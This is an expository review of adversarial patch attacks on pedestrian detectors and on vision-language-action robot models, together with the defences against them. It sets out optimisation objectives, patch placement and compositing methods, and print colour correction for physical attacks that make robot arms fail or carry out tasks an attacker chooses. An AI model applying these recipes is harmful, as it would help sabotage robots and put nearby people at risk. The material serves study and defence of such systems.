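The test has an average of only 18 frames per type of patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations, even before changes of angle, so the test can show broad trends but not how a particular patch behaves in a particular condition.

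The adapted attacks matter more for interpreting these results, but Zheng and colleagues report them only for digital images. In front of the camera, LGS therefore succeeded only against patches that nobody had designed to evade it. An attacker can weaken LGS by making the pattern smoother, which many attackers already do to help a patch survive printing.

Small pedestrians also cause problems for these defences. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested PAD and NAPGuard on its own patches in high-resolution driving images. NAPGuard's average precision at finding the patch fell from 99.5% on ordinary pedestrian photographs to between 43% and 58% on the driving images. PAD often missed the patch or removed part of the background instead. On two of the four driving datasets, the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it, and on one of these its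 success rate rose from 38% to 51%.

More recent defences address some of these weaknesses. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model to counter both patches that hide objects and patches that create false ones, and reports good results in real scenes and against attacks adapted to it. Patterned clothing is harder to treat as a patch with clear edges. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes an earlier attack that repeated its pattern across a whole T-shirt so that it would work from every side. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in the physical world.

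## Patches in the view of robots

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image does not change what its camera sees next, but a robot that makes a wrong movement does. Researchers now control many robot arms with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual design:

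1. A visual encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A language encoder does the same for each piece of the instruction.
3. A language model combines the two and produces an action. In OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, the action moves the gripper, turns it, and opens or closes it.

The arm carries out the action, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, up to several hundred times per task. The patch has to keep working throughout, even if the arm passes in front of it or a camera on the robot's wrist views it from changing distances and angles. A patch that works also pushes the arm into positions that may not appear in the attacker's training images, which were taken during normal runs.

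### Wrong actions and failed tasks

One wrong action often does no lasting harm, because the next image shows the error and the model can correct it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both attack precision and attack success rate. Attack precision is the share of steps in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen action, such as staying still. Its attack success rate is the share of runs in which the robot fails its task.

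Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the limit is 220. A patch that freezes the arm at every other step has an attack precision of 50%, but the robot still finishes after 200 steps, so the attack fails. Another patch might affect only one step, for a precision of about 1%, but ruin the task because the gripper is carrying a cup at that moment.

The failure rate under attack includes failures that the patch's pattern did not cause. Han and colleagues tested OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the patch's place. It failed in 86.0% under their black-box attack, so the optimised pattern accounts for 46.5 percentage points. An older method that they adapted for comparison had a failure rate of 42.3%, hardly more than the ordinary picture.

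### A universal patch optimised on features

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, optimised a universal patch on OpenVLA and tested it on other models. Models represent actions differently, so the attack targets the visual encoder's features instead. Let z_i be the features of the i-th training image without the patch, and z̃_i the features with it. The main objective is to maximise

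|z̃_i − z_i| + λ · C

averaged over the images, where |…| adds up the absolute differences, λ is a weight, and C is

−log [ e^(sim(z_i, z̃_i)/τ) / (sum over j of e^(sim(z_i, z̃_j)/τ)) ]

Here sim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, j runs over the images in the batch, and τ is a constant. With two images, C is near 0 when each patched image clearly resembles its own clean version, and rises to 0.69 when a clean image resembles both patched images equally. The first term makes the change large, and C controls its direction. Two smaller terms draw the model's attention to the patch and move the patch's features away from the instruction.

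Each round of the optimisation has three steps:

1. Give the patch a random position, rotation and skew.
2. Hold the pattern fixed and use PGD to find a faint change to the image that weakens the patch's effect.
3. Hold that change fixed and update the pattern to strengthen the effect, drawing new positions and clipping the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

The second step imitates a model with some adversarial training, because attacks made on such models tend to transfer better.

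The patch's position was therefore random during optimisation. In the tests, the researchers fixed it by hand for each suite so that the patch would not cover any objects. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four suites. All these tests ran in simulation, and the paper labels the last column "physical" only because those patches came from images of real robots.

| Model | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real-robot images |
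|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (gradients) | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

The patch transferred well to the OpenVLA-OFT models, which are fine-tuned from OpenVLA. It lowered the success of π0, which has a different architecture and training data, by only 6 to 8.5 points. In Xu and colleagues' tests, patches of random noise lowered π0's success on the same benchmark by about 5 points, so this drop is little evidence that the pattern itself transferred.

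Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect transfer. They assume that a second model's features are roughly a linear function of the first model's. If the patch shifts the first model's features by a distance Δ, it shifts the second model's by at least

σ · Δ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which the linear function stretches any direction, and ε limits the error of the approximation. With σ = 0.5, Δ = 10 and ε = 2, the shift is at least 3. With σ = 0.1, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. The researchers found that a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in the second model's features, but they do not report σ. With so many features it could easily be close to zero, so the bound explains the idea better than it predicts results.

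The feature objective accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. Without it, the OpenVLA-OFT models in the third row completed 85.75% of tasks instead of 61.5%. Removing the attention term, the instruction term or the PGD step changed the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points, which could be chance over 400 runs.

### A patch beneath a chosen object

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, wanted a patch that disrupts how a robot handles one particular object. They put a 25-centimetre square patch on the simulated table, beneath the first movable object mentioned in the instruction. This rule fixed the patch's position, so they optimised only its pattern.

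Many robots have one camera watching the scene and another on the wrist. Xu and colleagues had pasted a separate patch into each view, which a single printed patch could not reproduce. Liu and colleagues instead composite the same square into both:

1. Place the patch's corners on the table in three dimensions.
2. Project them into each camera's image, which gives the correct perspective.
3. Work out the patch's colour at each pixel by interpolation.
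4. Show the patch only where nothing stands in front of it.

For the last step, the mask is 1 where the patch is no further from the camera than the scene, within a small tolerance. If the table under a mug is 80 centimetres away and the mug is 72, the patch does not cover the mug's pixels. Both views share the same random rotation, brightness and contrast, and gradients from both update the same pattern.

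The researchers optimised the pattern on FastWAM, a world action model, which is also trained to predict how a scene will change. The objective is to change the features from which FastWAM computes its next 32 actions. One version of the objective measures the size of the change relative to the original features, and the other measures only the change in direction. If the patch doubled every feature, the first measure would be 1 and the second 0.

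The next table gives the percentage of simulated tasks completed with the second version; the first did about as well. Each percentage is based on 400 runs. The last column shows the result for the same pattern at the most harmful of three other places on the tabletop.

| Model | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Optimised pattern under the object | Optimised pattern elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
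| FastWAM (gradients) | 95.5 | 62.25 | 32.5 | 73.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.0 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 81.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 86.0 | 38.75 | 74.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| π0 | 93.0 | 76.25 | 26.0 | 50.5 |

The optimised pattern transferred to the four models that the attacker had not used, lowering success by 37.5 to 55.5 percentage points more than a random pattern did. On FastWAM, which the attacker had used, the difference was only about 30 points, because even a random pattern lowered success so much. In the Spatial suite, for example, FastWAM completed 55% of tasks with the random pattern and 49% with the optimised one.

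Placement also mattered. On FastWAM, a random pattern beneath the object did more harm than the optimised pattern did at any of the other three positions. But the comparison favours the position beneath the object, because the pattern was optimised only there.

Liu and colleagues also reran Lu and colleagues' method with FastWAM as the source model and put the resulting patch beneath the object. π0 then completed 49.0% of tasks, far fewer than in Lu and colleagues' own tests. It is unclear whether the source model or the patch's placement made the difference, because both had changed.

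To test whether the attacker could choose which object the robot would fail on, the researchers took six Long tasks with two movable objects each and moved the finished patch beneath the second object. Across the five models, the robots completed 7 of 300 runs. In 265 of the 293 failures (90%), the robot had already handled the first object correctly, so the failures were concentrated on the chosen object. For π0, the share was 69%. The test did not include a random pattern beneath the second object, and such a pattern might have caused some of the same failures.

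### Planning an attack from the first few frames

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker watch only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attacker must then commit to one patch for the rest of the run. "Partially observable" refers to this limit on what the attacker sees, not to how much of the patch is visible.

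The attacker uses a map of the model's attention to choose the patch's position. For each small square of the last observed frame, the attacker takes the highest attention from any word of the instruction, then picks the 3 by 3 block of squares with the largest total. The attacker then optimises the patch's pattern with gradient steps to shift the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply. On the Goal suite, this placement beat random placement.

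In simulation, OpenVLA's average failure rate rose from 58.7% when the attacker had seen 10 frames to 81.0% with 30 frames, and was 80.7% with 40. Watching more frames gives the attacker more information but leaves less of the task to disrupt.

These rates should be treated with some caution. Wang and colleagues define attack success as the share of all runs that fail, and report 12.0% for an older attack on the Long suite. But Han and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found that OpenVLA failed nearly half of the Long tasks without any patch. Wang and colleagues may have left out runs that fail even without a patch, though their definition doesn't mention this.

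### Covering part of the patch

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measured how hiding part of a patch affects the attack. They attacked three models that produce an intermediate plan, such as a box around the target object, before acting. An attack counts as successful only if the robot completes a different task chosen by the attacker. The table shows success rates in simulation as percentages.

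| Part covered | Share of the patch covered | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 10% | 44.4 | 62.9 | 8.6 |
| Edge | 25% | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Edge | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 10% | 2.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 25% | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Centre | 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Covering a tenth of the patch disrupted the attack far more at the centre than at the edge. When half of the patch was covered, the robots' paths matched the attacker's chosen path about as poorly as they did with random noise. So the patch had lost its influence over the robots' movement, rather than just missing the attacker's strict target.

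Huang and colleagues suggest covering random parts of the patch during optimisation. Liu and colleagues' depth mask already does something similar, and their patch worked with an object standing on it. However, they only needed to make the robot fail, which is much easier, and they did not test the patch without the depth mask.

A printed patch also worked when Huang and colleagues fixed it in place as a tablecloth and put objects on top. GraspVLA carried out the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, compared with 5 of 15 for a smaller print with nothing on it. The tablecloth was about six times as large, so these results don't rule out that covering a patch weakens the attack.

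### Learning how colours will photograph

For the prints, Huang and colleagues corrected the colours during optimisation. They printed a board of colours, photographed it, and trained a small network to predict the photographed colour from the digital one. The network takes red, green and blue values, passes them through two layers of 16 units, and returns three new values. It has only 387 adjustable numbers. The patched image becomes

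x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ H(C(p))

where C is the colour correction and H warps the patch onto the table. C does not alter the file that goes to the printer. It shows the robot's model, during optimisation, roughly the colours that the camera will later record.

Suppose that a digital red value of 0.8 photographs as 0.60 and a value of 1.0 as 0.62. Without the correction, raising red from 0.8 to 1.0 could appear to help the attack, although the camera would record a change of only 0.02. The correction makes the gradient reflect this smaller change, so the attack has to find colours that still differ after printing. An alternative is to measure which colours can be printed and limit the pattern to those.

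The network treats every pixel alike, so it can't represent a shadow or glare on one side of the patch. A new printer, camera or lamp may also require a new board. Huang and colleagues show that the corrected image looks more like the real photograph, but they don't compare attack success rates with and without the correction, so it is unknown how much the correction helps the attack.

### Printed patches in front of real arms

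Wang and colleagues report the clearest physical results. They mounted an 18-centimetre printed patch on a stand facing an overhead camera and ran OpenVLA on a real arm, with 50 trials per condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, far too much to be due to chance. The presence of a print may explain part of the loss, because an ordinary picture lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16 percentage points in Han and colleagues' simulations. Wang and colleagues report no trials with an unoptimised print.

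The other trials are demonstrations rather than measurements. Lu and colleagues placed a printed patch at various positions and ran three tasks three times each, and the robot failed every time. Liu and colleagues report that both versions of their patch disrupted a real robot.

Han and colleagues put their print in view of a robot arm that was placing a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped, resumed when they removed the print, and stopped again when they returned it. This is stronger evidence that the print caused the stops than a comparison of separate runs would be, but a test with a blank sheet would have been needed to show whether the pattern was necessary.

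### Retraining the visual encoder

Xu and colleagues proposed a defence in October 2025 that retrains only the visual encoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. With E₀ for the original encoder and E for the new one, training minimises

α · |E(x) − E₀(x)|² + (1 − α) · |E(x′) − E₀(x)|²

The first term preserves the features of clean images, and the second makes the features of patched images match those of clean ones. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. The attack keeps updating the patch during training and periodically restarts it from random values, so the encoder is trained on many different patterns.

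The researchers tested the defence on OpenVLA in simulation, against their own patch and two older ones, UADA and UPA. UADA pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, and UPA changes the direction of movement. The table gives the percentage of failed tasks, averaged over the four suites.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
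| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Xu and colleagues' patch | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |

The defence removed almost all the harm from random noise but only part of the harm from optimised patches. It helped least on long tasks, where the robot still failed 91.2% of runs with Xu and colleagues' patch, compared with 49.0% without a patch. Simple image processing helped less. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compressing or blurring the camera images lowered their attack's success by less than 2 percentage points.

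The failure rate on clean tasks rose by about 1.5 points on average, but the change varied between suites. It rose from 14.1% to 17.9% on Spatial and from 12.0% to 17.3% on Object, while it fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on Goal.

Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether they optimised new patches against the retrained encoder, as a determined attacker would. They also note that their training images aren't labelled with object positions, so a patch sometimes covers an important object. The second term then trains the encoder to produce the features of an object hidden from the camera.
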